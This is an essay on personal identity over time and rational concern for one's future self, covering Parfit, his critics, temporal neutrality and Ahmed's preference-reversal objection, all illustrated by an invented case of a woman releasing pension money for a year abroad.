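# Personal identity over time and the authority of present over future selves

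## What makes someone the same person later in life?

The problem of personal identity over time, a problem in metaphysics, is what makes a person at one time the same person as someone at another. John Locke gave it its modern form in the seventeenth century, when he tied a person's identity to consciousness and memory rather than to the body or the soul. The problem also matters in practice, because people make decisions that affect them much later. A saver, a smoker or a student choosing a career makes decisions for someone who may by then have other wants and values. The person choosing has full authority over that later life if others should follow her decision because it is hers, whether or not it is the best one. Whether she has that authority depends partly on how she is related to the later person.

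In an invented case, a woman of 30 asks an AI assistant to prepare the papers to release 20,000 from her pension so that she can spend a year abroad. If she left the money there and it grew by 4% a year after inflation, it would be worth about 79,000 when she is 65. She knows this and still wants to go. Her later self, at 65, would then go without the money her present self spent on the year abroad. Here, "present self" and "later self" mean the same human being at the time of the choice and at a later time, without assuming that these are one person or two.

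### Identity, concern and authority

In everyday talk, people treat three questions about this case as one. Is the woman of 65 the same person as the woman of 30? How much reason does the woman of 30 have to care what happens to the woman of 65? And who has the authority to decide about the money?

The question of identity over time is whether an earlier and a later person are one person or two, which is easily confused with the question of whether someone has changed. When friends say that a woman came back from her year abroad a different person, they assume that she came back. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Personal Identity*, Eric Olson points out that asking whether someone is still the sort of person she was presupposes that she still exists, while the question of persistence is whether she does.

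Selfish concern about the future usually goes with identity, but the two can be separated. Olson imagines surgeons who are about to put one person's brain into another person's head. The patient who wakes up will be in terrible pain unless one of the two pays a large sum beforehand. If both are entirely selfish, which of them has a reason to pay? One might first work out who the patient will be. Or one might answer that the brain's owner should pay because the patient will have her memories and character, whether or not she is the patient.

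Even in ordinary law, authority does not always depend on identity. For example, a trustee makes decisions about money that belongs to someone else, and an adult under guardianship does not control her own money. Still, many people feel that identity must be the basis for all such matters. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) describes this intuition, it seems that a person can be responsible only for what she herself did, and that her special concern for a future person makes sense only if that person will be her. Gurba (2023), in *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?*, reports that Olson and David Shoemaker both treat numerical identity as irrelevant to responsibility and self-concern, but argues that any account of identity has ethical implications.

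### Is there a further fact?

Suppose someone knew everything about the woman's body, brain, memories, plans and character over the 35 years. Non-reductionists think they might still have to find out whether the woman of 65 is the same person. They think identity is a further fact, usually the presence of the same soul, and that it holds completely or not at all. Reductionists think there would be nothing left to find out. The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017) was their most influential advocate, and Suikkanen's *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories* sets out his position as two claims. The first is that a person's identity over time just consists in certain more particular facts. The second is that these facts can be described impersonally, without presupposing that the same person is present throughout, or even that she exists.

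Parfit's main comparison in *Later selves and moral principles* is between persons and nations. Once historians know how far England's people and political institutions carried over after the Norman Conquest, there is no further fact about whether it remained the same nation. Parfit holds that persons are like this, and he uses kinship to explain why it seems otherwise. In one sense, all of someone's relatives are equally her relatives, yet a sister is a closer relative than a distant cousin. He thinks "same person" also has no degrees, even though the relation behind it does.

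Reductionists disagree about which facts make someone the same person over time. Some say the survival of the body, the brain or a single biological life. Parfit preferred psychological facts, which must be stated carefully.

### Connectedness and continuity

On the simplest psychological account, a past person is me if and only if I can remember her experiences. Olson retells an old objection in which a student pays a fine for overdue library books. As a middle-aged lawyer, she remembers paying it. As an old woman, she remembers her legal career but nothing of her youth. By the memory test, the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, yet the old woman is not the student. That is impossible because identity is transitive: if A is B and B is C, then A is C.

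The repair is to use chains, and to admit more than memory into them. Parfit starts from direct psychological relations. One holds between an experience and a later memory of it, another between an intention and the act that carries it out, a third between different expressions of a lasting trait. He then builds up three notions:

- *Psychological connectedness* is the holding of such direct relations between a person at two times. There can be many of them or few, so it comes in degrees.
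- *Strong connectedness* is enough of them. As Suikkanen reports the definition, enough means at least half the number that hold over every day in the life of nearly every actual person.
- *Psychological continuity* is the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

An example with invented numbers shows how much connectedness and continuity can differ. It uses five-year steps instead of daily ones. At 30 the woman has 20 items that could link her to a later time, of which 12 are memories and 8 are traits, convictions and plans. Every five years she loses 4 of the 20 items she then has, old and recent alike, and gains 4 new ones. Two ages count as strongly connected if they share at least 10 items.

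| Age | Memories left from age 30 | Traits, convictions and plans left from age 30 | Total left from age 30 | Items shared with five years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | 8 | 20 | – |
| 35 | 9 | 7 | 16 | 16 |
| 40 | 7 | 6 | 13 | 16 |
| 45 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 50 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 55 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 16 |
| 60 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| 65 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 16 |

Every step in the chain is strong, so continuity is unbroken from 30 to 65. Direct connectedness with the woman at 30 falls below the threshold somewhere between 45 and 50, and at 65 only one memory and three traits remain. Her plan to go abroad would be among the first connections lost, since people replace ambitions once they have fulfilled them.

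Because identity is transitive, only continuity can be its criterion. On Parfit's account, as in common sense, the woman of 65 is therefore the same person as the woman of 30. But he thought connectedness was the more important element in survival. In *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) considered this clearly true of some imaginary beings who live on indefinitely by dividing, and acknowledged that showing it for human lives would take more argument than he had room for.

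How fast the connections fade also depends on which links one counts. Olson prefers to define the direct links causally, so that a later person is connected with me now if her states of mind are as they are in large part because of mine. By this definition, the sleeper is still connected with her earlier self, because her beliefs persist through the night even though she remembers nothing while asleep. The woman of 65 may also have more links to her youth than the table shows, because a skill or an outlook can result largely from years she no longer remembers.

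Connectedness can fail over a very short time too. In *Reasons and persons*, Parfit (1984) describes taking sleeping pills that left him awake for an hour, the second half of which he could not remember the next day. If he solved a practical problem in that half-hour, he would not wake up with the intention to act on it, so he had to write himself a letter. He once found one under his razor. In some respects, his relation to himself the next morning was like a relation to another person, though nobody would say that a person had died in the night.

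An old worry is that all of this is circular. If I can remember only my own experiences, then calling something a memory already assumes that the person who had the experience was me. Parfit borrows a solution from Sydney Shoemaker. A *quasi-memory* is an apparent memory of an experience that someone had, whether or not that person is the one remembering, and it depends on that experience in the way ordinary memories do. Ordinary memories are quasi-memories of one's own experiences. In one of Parfit's illustrations, a woman called Jane has some of Paul's memory traces copied into her brain and afterwards seems to remember a white church across the water in Venice. Without a concept like quasi-memory, the second reductionist claim, that one can give the facts impersonally, would fail.

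### One brain, two survivors

Identity and continuity have gone together so far, but they cannot in the case that Parfit took from David Wiggins for his best-known argument.

In one thought experiment, surgeons move a person's whole brain into another body, and whoever wakes up has her character and apparent memories. Most people agree, after some thought, that she has survived. People can also survive losing half the brain, since surgeons sometimes remove a hemisphere to treat severe epilepsy. So she should survive if the surgeons transplant one half of her brain and destroy the other. In a further case, they transplant both halves, each into a different body. (Real hemispheres are not alike, but the argument can assume that hers are.) Two people wake up, Lefty and Righty, each with her character and apparent memories. The problem is to say what has happened to her.

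She would have survived as Lefty if Righty's operation had failed, and as Righty if Lefty's had. She might have died when both operations succeeded, but Parfit asks how a double success could be a failure.

She might be one of the two, but nothing could make her Lefty rather than Righty, since each is related to her in exactly the same way.

She also does not seem to be both Lefty and Righty. They can live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise each other if they meet, so they are two people, and one person cannot be identical with two. Parfit does consider how one person could have a divided mind. He imagines someone who can disconnect his hemispheres at will during a mathematics exam, work on two calculations in separate streams of consciousness, and then reunite his mind to write out the better one. He remains one person, but his mind is divided only briefly and he has only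 one body. Lefty and Righty have separate bodies and their minds never reunite, so there is little reason to call them one person.

Every answer about identity therefore looks bad, but Parfit proposes that this does not matter. If Righty had died on the table, the woman's relation to Lefty would have been as good as ordinary survival. Righty's recovery in another room changes nothing in that relation, so it still contains everything worth having in survival, even if the rules of identity mean we cannot say that she *is* Lefty. Treating division as death would be like refusing a drug that doubles one's remaining years, except that with division the extra years run side by side. In his view, what matters is psychological connectedness and continuity, which he later called Relation R, and identity matters only because it accompanies them in real life.

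Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that what matters in survival depends only on my present self, my future self and the relations between them. The second is that whether Lefty is me also depends on something outside these, whether Righty exists. It follows that identity is not what matters in survival.

Anyone who wants to hold that identity matters has to deny one of these premises. David Lewis denied that identity depends on outside facts. On his view, two people were there all along, sharing a body and a mental life until the operation separated them, much as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac before they fork. This keeps the link between identity and what matters, but it has the strange implication that two people were thinking each of the woman's thoughts before the operation. Chappell doubts that Lewis and Parfit differ in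 substance, since Lewis also settles by stipulation how much connectedness one person requires. The more common response, which Olson describes, is to add that continuity makes for identity only when it does not branch. This is consistent but odd, because it implies that saving the second half of the woman's brain kills her. Anyone who would still want the surgeons to save both halves has in effect accepted Parfit's conclusion.

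Parfit's divided-brain argument is strong, but it claims less than readers often suppose. By his own account, it shows only that what matters need not be one-to-one. This separates identity from the grounds for concern, but it doesn't show that those grounds come in degrees and can weaken, which is the relevant question for a woman looking 35 years ahead.

### The combined spectrum

Parfit's second argument comes closer to that. It uses a long series of possible operations. In the first, surgeons do nothing, and Parfit wakes up as usual. In the next, they replace a few of his cells with cells modelled on those of the actress Greta Garbo, so he wakes with one or two apparent memories of her life and perhaps a slight taste for acting. They replace more cells in each later operation. In the last, they destroy his brain and body and build an exact replica of Garbo out of new matter. Each operation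 differs from the next by only a few cells and a trivial shift in psychology.

The person who wakes is plainly Parfit at the near end of the row and plainly not Parfit at the far end. If a sharp line runs somewhere in between, a handful of cells makes the difference between his living and his dying. No experiment could locate that line, since asking the patient who she thinks she is would prove nothing. Chappell numbers the mixtures and wonders what could make number 721 still Parfit and number 722 somebody else. Parfit held instead that in the middle there is no answer. He called "Will it be me?" an *empty question* in such cases, because someone who knew exactly which cells and memories would carry over would already know everything about what was going to happen.

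Parfit acknowledged that this is hard to accept. If one of these patients is going to be in agony, most people feel that the agony must either be their own or not. He credits Bernard Williams with showing how natural it is to believe that the question must have an all-or-nothing answer, and that one risks getting it wrong. In 1971 Parfit admitted that he could not disprove this belief, only make it seem implausible. In *Reasons and persons* he reported that he could believe the reductionist view on reflection, and that his remaining doubts seemed to him irrational.

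Another objection to Parfit relies on the view, held by some philosophers, that every vague word has a sharp boundary which nobody can know. On this view, an exact number of grains makes a heap, and a hidden line in the spectrum would not be a serious problem. Suikkanen cites Roy Sorensen for this objection, and Torin Alter and Stuart Rachels for a defence. Even if Sorensen is right, such a boundary seems too slight to matter much. If only a word's hidden boundary separates two neighbouring patients, it would be strange for Parfit to fear for his life on one side of it and feel nothing on the other.

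An ordinary woman of 65 is far from the middle of this spectrum. She has the same living brain she had at 30 and an unbroken chain of strong connections, so her identity is not indeterminate. But a point Chappell draws out about concern still applies to her. If identity is all or nothing, while what is worth caring about diminishes gradually along the spectrum, then concern for oneself should follow the underlying connections. It is a further question, about rational prudence, whether that entitles her to count the 79,000 for less because few connections will be left at 65.

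It is not settled whether reductionists have any reason for special concern about their own futures. According to Chappell, Parfit thought one could defensibly claim or deny that Relation R provides such a reason. Chappell resists the denial because of its implications. If nobody outlives the present moment, shooting someone merely prevents a new and very similar person from coming into existence, which makes it comparable to contraception.

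### The rivals, 35 years on

Parfit and his rivals agree that an ordinary woman of 65 is the person who withdrew the money at 30. They disagree about what makes her the same person, and therefore about what could make that no longer true.

**The animal view.** Animalists hold that each of us is a biological organism and lasts as long as the organism does. The woman of 65 is the woman of 30 because the same animal has been alive all along. The count in the table makes no difference to this, and she would be the same individual even if dementia had taken every memory and trait. The view fits some firm beliefs. People looking at an ultrasound picture think they see someone who will grow up, though no adult is psychologically continuous with a twelve-week foetus. A problem for rival views also supports it. Suppose the woman would go wherever her brain went. The organism would stay behind with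 an empty skull, so she and the organism are two different things. But the organism now has a working brain and presumably thinks, so two thinkers are filling in the pension form, and it is hard to see how either could know which one she is.

Psychological theorists have several answers, each with difficulties. Some deny that organisms think, which Olson considers easy to say but hard to defend. Others hold that the animal constitutes the person without being identical to her, which *Personal identity* (Schechtman, 2017) lists among the main replies. Parfit briefly adopted animalism in the 1990s, then returned to a refined version of his earlier position. He later answered that each of us is the part of a human being that does the thinking. Olson (2015) objects that this is inconsistent with every psychological-continuity account of identity, including Parfit's.

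The dispute matters less for the pension case than its intensity suggests. Animalism is a form of reductionism, since the continuing life of an organism is the sort of particular fact that reductionists have in mind. An animalist can also accept the lesson of the division case and base concern for the future on psychology, even though she bases identity on the animal. Her view is counterintuitive in transplant cases, because she has to say that a woman whose brain is moved into another head stays behind without it.

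The **simple view** holds that identity is a further fact beyond physical and psychological continuity. Some who hold this view believe in souls. Others, such as Trenton Merricks, hold only that identity has no informative conditions, so such continuity is evidence that a person has persisted but does not guarantee it. Either way, the woman at 65 is the same person she was at 30, just as fully as she was at 31, even if her memories have faded.

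On the simple view, personal identity is a further fact beyond continuities such as those of memory and intention. Joseph Butler in the eighteenth century and Richard Swinburne in the twentieth argued that without this further fact, nobody would have a reason to care about their own future. Parfit (1982) answers that the continuities must matter even on the simple view, because a person who kept her identity but lost every connection of memory and intention could not act, plan or think. This seems right, but a defender of the simple view can reply that the continuities matter because of what they let that same person do.

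The more damaging reply goes back to Locke. If a bare soul makes the woman who she is, whatever thoughts it contains, another soul could replace it overnight and leave all her memories intact. Nobody would notice, including her. This could be happening every minute, and no evidence could show that it was even unlikely. The pensioner with the right face, memories and signature might then be a different person from the woman who signed. Chappell concludes that the contents of a mind matter, not what holds them. He goes further than Parfit, who allowed that good evidence of reincarnation could have supported non-reductionism. Chappell thinks that souls which carried memories from one life to the next would only be another way of producing the same continuity.

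**The narrative view.** The American philosopher Marya Schechtman looks for unity in a person's whole life. Schechtman (2011), in *Personal identity*, describes narrative views as those on which persons are narrative in form and the unity of a person's life is the unity of a narrative. Her book *Staying Alive* (2014), as her interviewer recounts in niin & näin's *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, compares identity to a piece of music, a structure that unfolds over time. The closing bars belong to the piece because of their place in the whole, even if they share few notes with the opening. Likewise, the woman of 65 could have only four items in common with the woman of 30 and still be living a later part of the same life, in which the year abroad and the smaller pension both have a place. Christine Korsgaard makes a related claim, that agency rather than Relation R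 unifies a person.

Reductionists can answer that this is a good account of something other than persistence. Schechtman herself distinguished the question of persistence from what she called the characterization question, which is about the traits and commitments that make someone who she is. A life story seems to address characterization, and there has to be a person for the story to be about. Reductionists can add that such a story draws on memories, intentions and values, which are also what connectedness consists of, and that it too comes in degrees. A woman who at 65 can make no sense of what she did at 30 has a less coherent life story than one who can.

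This is a persuasive answer about identity, but it explains concern for one's future self less well. The connections in the table are lost one by one. A woman of 30 who thinks of old age as the last part of her own life has a reason to provide for it that does not weaken as her memories fade.

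## Is it rational to care less about one's own distant future?

A woman of 30 may have reason to care about herself at 65 and still wonder how much. The traditional answer is *temporal neutrality*, the view that the timing of a benefit within a person's life does not in itself affect how much it counts. The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1838–1900) gave the view its classic statement, which Brink (2010) quotes in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*: "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now." In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick considered this principle of prudence self-evident, and John Rawls later described such neutrality as a feature of being rational.

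A temporally neutral person can still have good reasons to want money sooner. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, gives three: she can invest it, she may be richer later and so benefit less from an extra sum, and she may die before she can use it. The 79,000 in the pension case already includes investment growth. If she had a one in ten chance of dying first, she should count the 79,000 as about 71,000. She might also get more out of a year abroad at 30 than out of anything she could buy at 65, and Sidgwick allowed that people's capacity for happiness may vary with age. As Brink points out, a neutral person can even prefer a life that gets better to one that gets worse, if she thinks the improvement makes the whole life better.

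None of these reasons involves caring less about the later self. To isolate that attitude, suppose the woman is certain to reach 65 and a given sum would do her as much good then as now. If she still gives the later benefit less weight, she has what economists call a pure time preference, and a temporally neutral person would say she is making a mistake.

### Neutral about times but not about persons

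An egoist may ask a utilitarian why he should give up his own happiness for the greater happiness of someone else. Brink quotes Sidgwick's admission that someone could similarly ask the egoist why he should sacrifice a present pleasure for a greater one in the future, and why he should care about his own future feelings any more than about other people's.

Parfit developed this question into an attack on the *self-interest theory*, the view that the supremely rational aim for each person is that her own life go as well as possible for her. Its main rival is the *present-aim theory*, the view that a person's reasons depend on what she wants or values at the time of acting. On either theory, a woman who cares a great deal about her old age has reason not to cash in her pension early. If she cares little about her old age, cashing it in is irrational according to the self-interest theory, but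 perhaps not according to the present-aim theory.

Sauchelli's *Introduction to the Collection* summarises the charge that the self-interest theory is relative to persons but neutral about times. The theory gives a woman reason to care whether a benefit goes to her or to her neighbour, but not whether she receives it at 30 or at 65. Parfit thought there were reasons to prefer a theory that is either neutral about both persons and times or relative to both. If a reason can have force for one person but not another, it seems it could also have force at one time but not another. Thomas Nagel had used the same parallel in the other direction, arguing that if the interests of one's future self provide reasons now, the interests of other people do too.

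The parallel shows that self-interest theorists need to explain why persons and times differ. Sidgwick's explanation was that the distinction between individuals is real and fundamental. He thought his question was unanswerable only for someone who shared David Hume's scepticism about identity over time. A reductionist need not be that sceptical, but she thinks that identity consists in relations, some of which weaken over the years. Parfit used this to argue against temporal neutrality.

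### Parfit's argument from degrees

The *extreme claim* is the view of Butler and Swinburne that, without a further fact, nobody has any special reason to care about her own future. *Practical consequences of reductionism* (1999), a set of university course notes, treats the claim as interesting only as part of an argument against reductionism. The argument is that people obviously do have such reasons, so a view that implies they don't must be false.

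In *Personal Identity and Rationality*, Parfit (1982) considers the extreme claim too strong and instead holds the *moderate claim*, that psychological continuity and connectedness can themselves give a person reason for special concern. He explains the extreme claim's appeal by comparing the further fact to the sun, and memory and intention to the moon. Memory and intention seem faint to someone who believes in the further fact, as the moon does in daylight, but without that belief they may seem the most important things, as the moon may be the brightest thing in the sky after sunset.

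He also rejects a quick argument against neutrality, which says that if reductionism is true, identity is a less deep fact than most people believe, and less deep facts plausibly matter less. A defender of prudence could accept this argument without changing their view, because identity might matter less than people thought and still matter more than anything else.

Parfit therefore relies on degrees. His argument begins by granting that identity matters:

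1. A person has reason to be specially concerned about her future because it is hers.
2. That a future person will be her just consists in psychological continuity and connectedness between her now and that person. (Parfit leaves the body aside, since he thinks bodily continuity has no rational importance by itself.)
3. Connectedness comes in degrees and is usually weaker over longer periods.
4. If a relation matters, a person can rationally give it less weight where it holds to a lower degree.
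5. So it is not irrational for her to care less about those parts of her future with which she is now less connected.

An obvious reply is that all of a person's future is equally her future. Parfit agrees, but thinks this is too trivial to help. He returns to his comparison with relatives, noting that someone's cousins and children are equally her relatives, but this does not entitle the cousins to the same share of her will. The analogy is imperfect, since we can call a child a closer relative than a cousin, but cannot call next year more *hers* than the year she turns 65. Parfit answers that the relevant relation holds between a person at one time and the same person at another, and that this relation has degrees, though identity does not.

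A defender of neutrality could instead deny the principle about lesser degrees. Parfit thinks she would then have to call it irrational to think *any* important relation matters less when it holds to a lesser degree, which almost nobody believes. A slight friendship matters less than a close one, for example. But the defender only needs to deny the principle for concern about oneself. Some relations do matter equally whatever their degree. A citizen's vote, for instance, counts the same whether she has lived in the country for five years or fifty. The defender would still have to explain why self-concern is more like a vote than a friendship.

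Parfit claims only that caring less is permissible. He allows that ordinary lives may always contain enough connectedness to make equal concern also reasonable. Brink finds Parfit's claim too modest, because if concern should be proportional to the relations that ground it, weaker relations would seem to require less concern.

Discounting by connectedness differs from discounting for time itself. Parfit is about as closely connected with himself in five days as with himself in five minutes, so he would have no reason to put off a painful treatment until next week if the delay made it worse. If a medicine will suppress the woman's usual character for a month and then wear off, she will be less connected with herself next week than with herself next year, and on Parfit's view she could even care less about next week. Psychologists have studied whether people actually discount by connectedness,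 but Parfit's claim is about what is rational.

### How much weight the pension needs

If the same amount of money would do the woman as much good at either age, cashing out is the better choice only if she gives her later self a weight below 20,000 divided by 79,000, or about 0.25. Whether Parfit's argument can justify a weight that low depends on what she counts. The table applies several ways of counting to the invented figures for her memories, traits and plans. The last row bases a tenth of her concern on continuity, which holds in full at 65, and the rest on connectedness.

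| What determines her concern | Weight at 65 | Value she gives the 79,000 at 30 | Better choice by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items (4 of 20 left) | 0.20 | 15,800 | Take the 20,000 |
| Memories only (1 of 12 left) | 0.08 | 6,600 | Take the 20,000 |
| Traits, convictions and plans only (3 of 8 left) | 0.38 | 29,600 | Leave it |
| All items, with a tenth of the weight on continuity | 0.28 | 22,100 | Leave it |

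Counting every item equally favours the year abroad, but only narrowly. She would do better to leave the money where it is if more than about 7% of her concern rested on continuity, or if she thought, as many people would, that her convictions matter more to who she is than her memories of particular afternoons. The figures assume that money is equally useful at both ages. If she would be poor at 65, and each unit of money did her twice as much good then, her later self's weight would have to fall below 0.13 for the year abroad to be the better choice.

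So the argument does not generally justify a young person's neglect of her old age. When it does apply, Parfit accepted that she may knowingly act against her interests over her whole life without being irrational. He still thought such imprudence regrettable, and suggested that we might criticise it as immoral instead.

### Compensation within a life

Brink answers Sidgwick's question by appealing to compensation. If the woman goes without something at 30 so that she will have more at 65, the same person makes the sacrifice and receives the benefit. If she goes without so that a stranger will have more, she gets nothing back unless the stranger chooses to repay her. Robert Nozick used this contrast against utilitarians, who would accept a loss to one person for the sake of a larger gain to another. Brink uses it to defend the self-interest theory's view that it matters *who* receives a benefit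 but not *when*.

Brink considers the objection that the self at 30 gets no more from helping the self at 65 than from helping a stranger. He replies that such selves are poor candidates for compensation. A momentary self does not last long enough to act or to receive anything in return. A longer stretch of life, such as a person's thirties, overlaps with countless others, such as the years from 28 to 37, and nothing settles which of them we should compensate. He compares these stretches to the strands of a rope, where the natural thing to count is the rope. He adds that many of the things people value, including long projects, are possible only for beings who last.

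Brink argues that the whole person can be the agent even when much of her life is still to come. He compares her to a nation, which can act through a few officials even though most of its people take no part. Similarly, a woman at 30 can act as the representative of the person whose life runs from birth to death.

These are good reasons not to treat momentary selves as agents, but Parfit does not do so. He says explicitly that a person at a time is not a new kind of entity. The agent in his argument is an ordinary person, who lives for many years but can be concerned about things only at particular times. She can agree that she will receive the 79,000 herself and still ask how much she should care about that now. Brink assumes in his reply that if she gets the money back, she must count it in full.

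Brink also has three objections to basing concern on connectedness. One is that an addict would have less reason to give up her addiction, and a neo-Nazi less reason to become tolerant, because each would become someone less connected with her present self. But Brink also explains that connectedness depends on influence and does not require similarity, so someone who reforms through her own efforts remains closely connected with the person she becomes. He is right, and this removes his counterexample. It also suggests that the pension figures understate how connected the woman will be with herself at 65, because some of her new convictions will come from her own decisions.

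Another of his objections is that identity depends on continuity, which does not fade. Parfit agrees about identity but claims that connectedness also *matters*. He supports this in *Reasons and Persons* by pointing out that most people would regret losing their oldest memories, even if an unbroken chain still linked them to their past. This is some evidence that we care about more than continuity, but weaker evidence that we may rationally care less about being poor at 65, since someone can regret forgetting her childhood and still want to be comfortable when she is old.

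Brink's most important objection is that all the stages of a life are equally parts of it, however closely they are connected, so a person should care equally about them all. He thinks Parfit's example of the will is misleading because the money in it belongs to one relative. If the money belonged to the whole family, equal shares would seem right. The pension case then depends on whether the savings belong to the woman at 30, to keep or give away as she likes, or to her life as a whole.

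Brink's argument assumes that a person's interests belong to her whole life, which begs the question against a reductionist. The comparison with a nation does not help, because officials have a duty to serve the whole country, and the dispute is about whether a woman at 30 has any such duty to the rest of her life. Reductionists can also doubt that compensation within a life settles the matter. Parfit suggests that imposing a hardship on a child for her own benefit as an adult may be unfair in a similar way to imposing it on one person to benefit another. He adds that a reductionist might give all such principles of fairness less weight. Brink explains temporal neutrality well for people who already think of their interests in terms of a whole life, but a reductionist can consistently reject that starting point.

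### Trades that cancel out

Ahmed's objection does not depend on who the agent is. He grants that a person's concern for her future selves could follow her psychological relations with them, but shows that someone with this pattern of concern would accept trades that leave her worse off.

Suppose that connectedness halves with every period and supplies 70% of a person's concern for her future, while continuity supplies the other 30% and never weakens. These numbers are invented, but they fit one of the formulas Ahmed examines. The weight she gives to well-being *t* periods ahead is:

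*w(t)* = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5^*t*

The present has a weight of 1 and the next period a weight of 0.65. Offered 10 units of well-being now or 14 next period, she values the 14 at 9.1 and takes the 10. Suppose both options are ten periods further away. The weights for periods 10 and 11 are both about 0.30, so she values the 10 units at about 3.0 and the 14 at about 4.2, and prefers the 14. But when period 10 arrives, she will prefer the 10. This is a *preference reversal*, a switch between two dated options caused only by their getting closer in time. Economists describe similar reversals in real people with models such as quasi-hyperbolic discounting, but here the reversal follows from a theory of what she has reason to care about.

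A trader can exploit someone whose preferences reverse as a future period gets closer. Suppose she expects 20 units in each period. At period 0, the trader offers to take 10 units from period 10 and add 14 at period 11, for a fee of 1 unit now. The exchange is worth about 1.2 units to her, so she pays. At period 10, he offers to take back the 14 units and give her 10 immediately, less a fee of half a unit. She now values the 14 units at 9.1, so she accepts the 9.5. She ends up with her original income less 1.5 units in fees.

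| | Period 0 | Period 10 | Period 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any trade | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| After the first trade | 19 | 10 | 34 |
| After the second trade | 19 | 19.5 | 20 |

The two trades cancel out except for the fees, so she ends up with less well-being in two periods and no more in any other. Ahmed's own example uses more extreme discounting to take someone from 60 units on each of two days to 50 on each. Foreseeing the second offer does not protect her, as long as the trader will make it whether or not she accepts the first. She knows she will accept the second offer either way, so at period 0 the first exchange still looks worth its fee.

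The problem arises because her discount rate is not constant. A one-period delay reduces a benefit's value to her by 35% if it starts now, and by almost nothing if it starts at period 10. Ahmed calls preferences *delay-consistent* if a delay of a given length reduces value by the same proportion whenever it begins. Someone with the same attitude to the future at every date is safe from this kind of exploitation only if her preferences are delay-consistent. Continuity makes delay-consistency impossible here because it behaves like a connection that never breaks. As the other connections disappear, continuity makes up a growing share of what is left, so the total falls more slowly.

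The same thing can happen without continuity. Ahmed imagines an object made of equal numbers of polonium and uranium atoms, which loses atoms quickly while the polonium decays, then slowly once mostly uranium remains. Memories and traits could fade in the same way. If a person lost half of her remaining memories and a fifth of her remaining traits each day, and the two had equal weight, a one-day delay starting tomorrow would reduce a benefit's value to 68% of what it was, and one starting the day after would reduce it to 72%. Concern based on connectedness alone is delay-consistent only if total connectedness fades at a steady rate, as it roughly does in the pension figures, where it falls by about a fifth every five years.

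Parfit's defenders could base concern on how *likely* a person is to be continuous with someone at a later date. Ahmed agrees that this may give a constant discount rate, but it discounts only for the risk of not surviving. It gives a woman who is certain to reach 65 no reason to care less about being 65.

They could also deny that a person's attitude to the future stays the same throughout her life. If she became more patient at exactly the right rate, her later choices would always agree with her earlier plans. Ahmed objects that her concern would then depend on the date as well as on her psychological relations, the only thing Parfit thought relevant. A defender might answer that people's characters settle as they get older, but it would be a coincidence if they settled at exactly the rate needed to prevent every reversal.

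It may also seem unrealistic to expect people to know how quickly their memories and traits will fade. Ahmed replies that Parfit's theory is about how people ought to weigh their futures, so it should also apply to those who do know. In any case, people need only know that character generally lasts longer than everyday memories.

Parfit claims only that caring less is permissible, so the woman does not have to reduce her concern as fast as her connections fade. With the formula above, she could discount by a steady 3% per period. Her later self would still have a weight of about 0.34 after 35 periods, and she would never have discounted more than the formula allows. A trader could not exploit her, and she would leave the pension alone. But she would keep discounting at 3% in the later periods, when she has hardly any connections left to lose, and this looks more like discounting for time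 itself.

Ahmed claims only that being open to exploitation plausibly makes someone irrational, and this too is debatable. A reductionist could say that each trade was the best choice given the woman's concerns when she made it, and that she loses because her concerns at the two times conflict. Something similar happens between people. Sauchelli explains that everyone can end up worse off when each person pursues her own interests, and that this need not refute the self-interest theory, because it is a theory of individual rationality. However, the woman can foresee the whole sequence of trades, and at both period 0 and period 10 she prefers the original 20 units in each period to the outcome she gets. This is a strong reason not to adopt such a pattern of concern, though it does not prove that either trade was irrational when she made it.

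Because releasing the pension is a single withdrawal, the woman could discount her old age without losing anything to a trader if nobody offers to reverse it when she is 45. She would be more exposed to such losses if she managed all her savings this way, paying a fee to lock money away and later a penalty to get it out.

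## Does acting at all require treating the later self as oneself?

A woman who pays to lock her savings away and later pays to get them out is working against herself, as two people with different plans for the same money might. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who acts has to treat herself as a single agent. She grants, for the sake of argument, Parfit's metaphysical claim that no deep fact makes a woman of 30 identical with whoever will occupy her body at 65. In her view, the woman still has practical reasons to regard that person as the same agent as herself.

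### One body

Korsgaard first asks what makes a person's many wants, habits and plans all hers at a single moment, even when some of them conflict. She takes up Parfit's example of patients whose surgeons cut the main bundle of nerves between the two halves of the brain. In some experiments each half seems unaware of what the other is doing, and one such man tried to hug his wife with one arm and push her away with the other. If the two halves disagreed and each sent its own orders to the limbs, neither would get anything done, so they have to agree on what to do with the one body they share.

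People also deliberate as though they were something over and above their desires. A woman who wants both to travel and to be comfortable in old age looks for a reason to act on one of these desires, rather than waiting to see which one moves her to act. In doing so, she relies on some principle or way of choosing that she regards as her own. Korsgaard claims only that anyone who has to choose must see herself this way; she does not infer that a soul does the choosing.

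This unifies a person only at the moment she chooses, and Korsgaard accepts that one lasting body could still house a series of agents. She extends the unity over time because most of what people care about takes time. Careers and friendships last for years, and even exercising for one's health assumes that one will be there to benefit. She first imagines a succession of agents in one body who need each other's cooperation to have any kind of life, but she calls this picture misleading because it assumes that the present self has reasons of its own, separate from those of later selves. A woman training to be a doctor gets many of her present reasons from identifying with someone who will qualify in several years. Without that future, she could not be doing what she is doing now. Korsgaard concludes that "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead," which reverses the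 usual view that people lead one life because they are one person.

The body matters in this argument only because people currently act with it. Thomas Nagel imagined a society that replaces everyone over 30 with a fresh copy each year. Korsgaard would count a whole series of copies as one person, since it could carry out plans and keep up relationships.

Korsgaard also accuses Parfit of inferring, without justification, what people have reason to do from a fact about identity. Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, replies that Parfit starts from the assumption that people have a reason to promote their own good, and uses metaphysics only to work out how far that reason extends. Anomaly adds that practical decisions always depend on facts that deliberation does not supply, such as which train goes to Brooklyn. This is a fair defence of Parfit, but Korsgaard can accept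 most of it, because she denies only that metaphysics must guide a person's choices.

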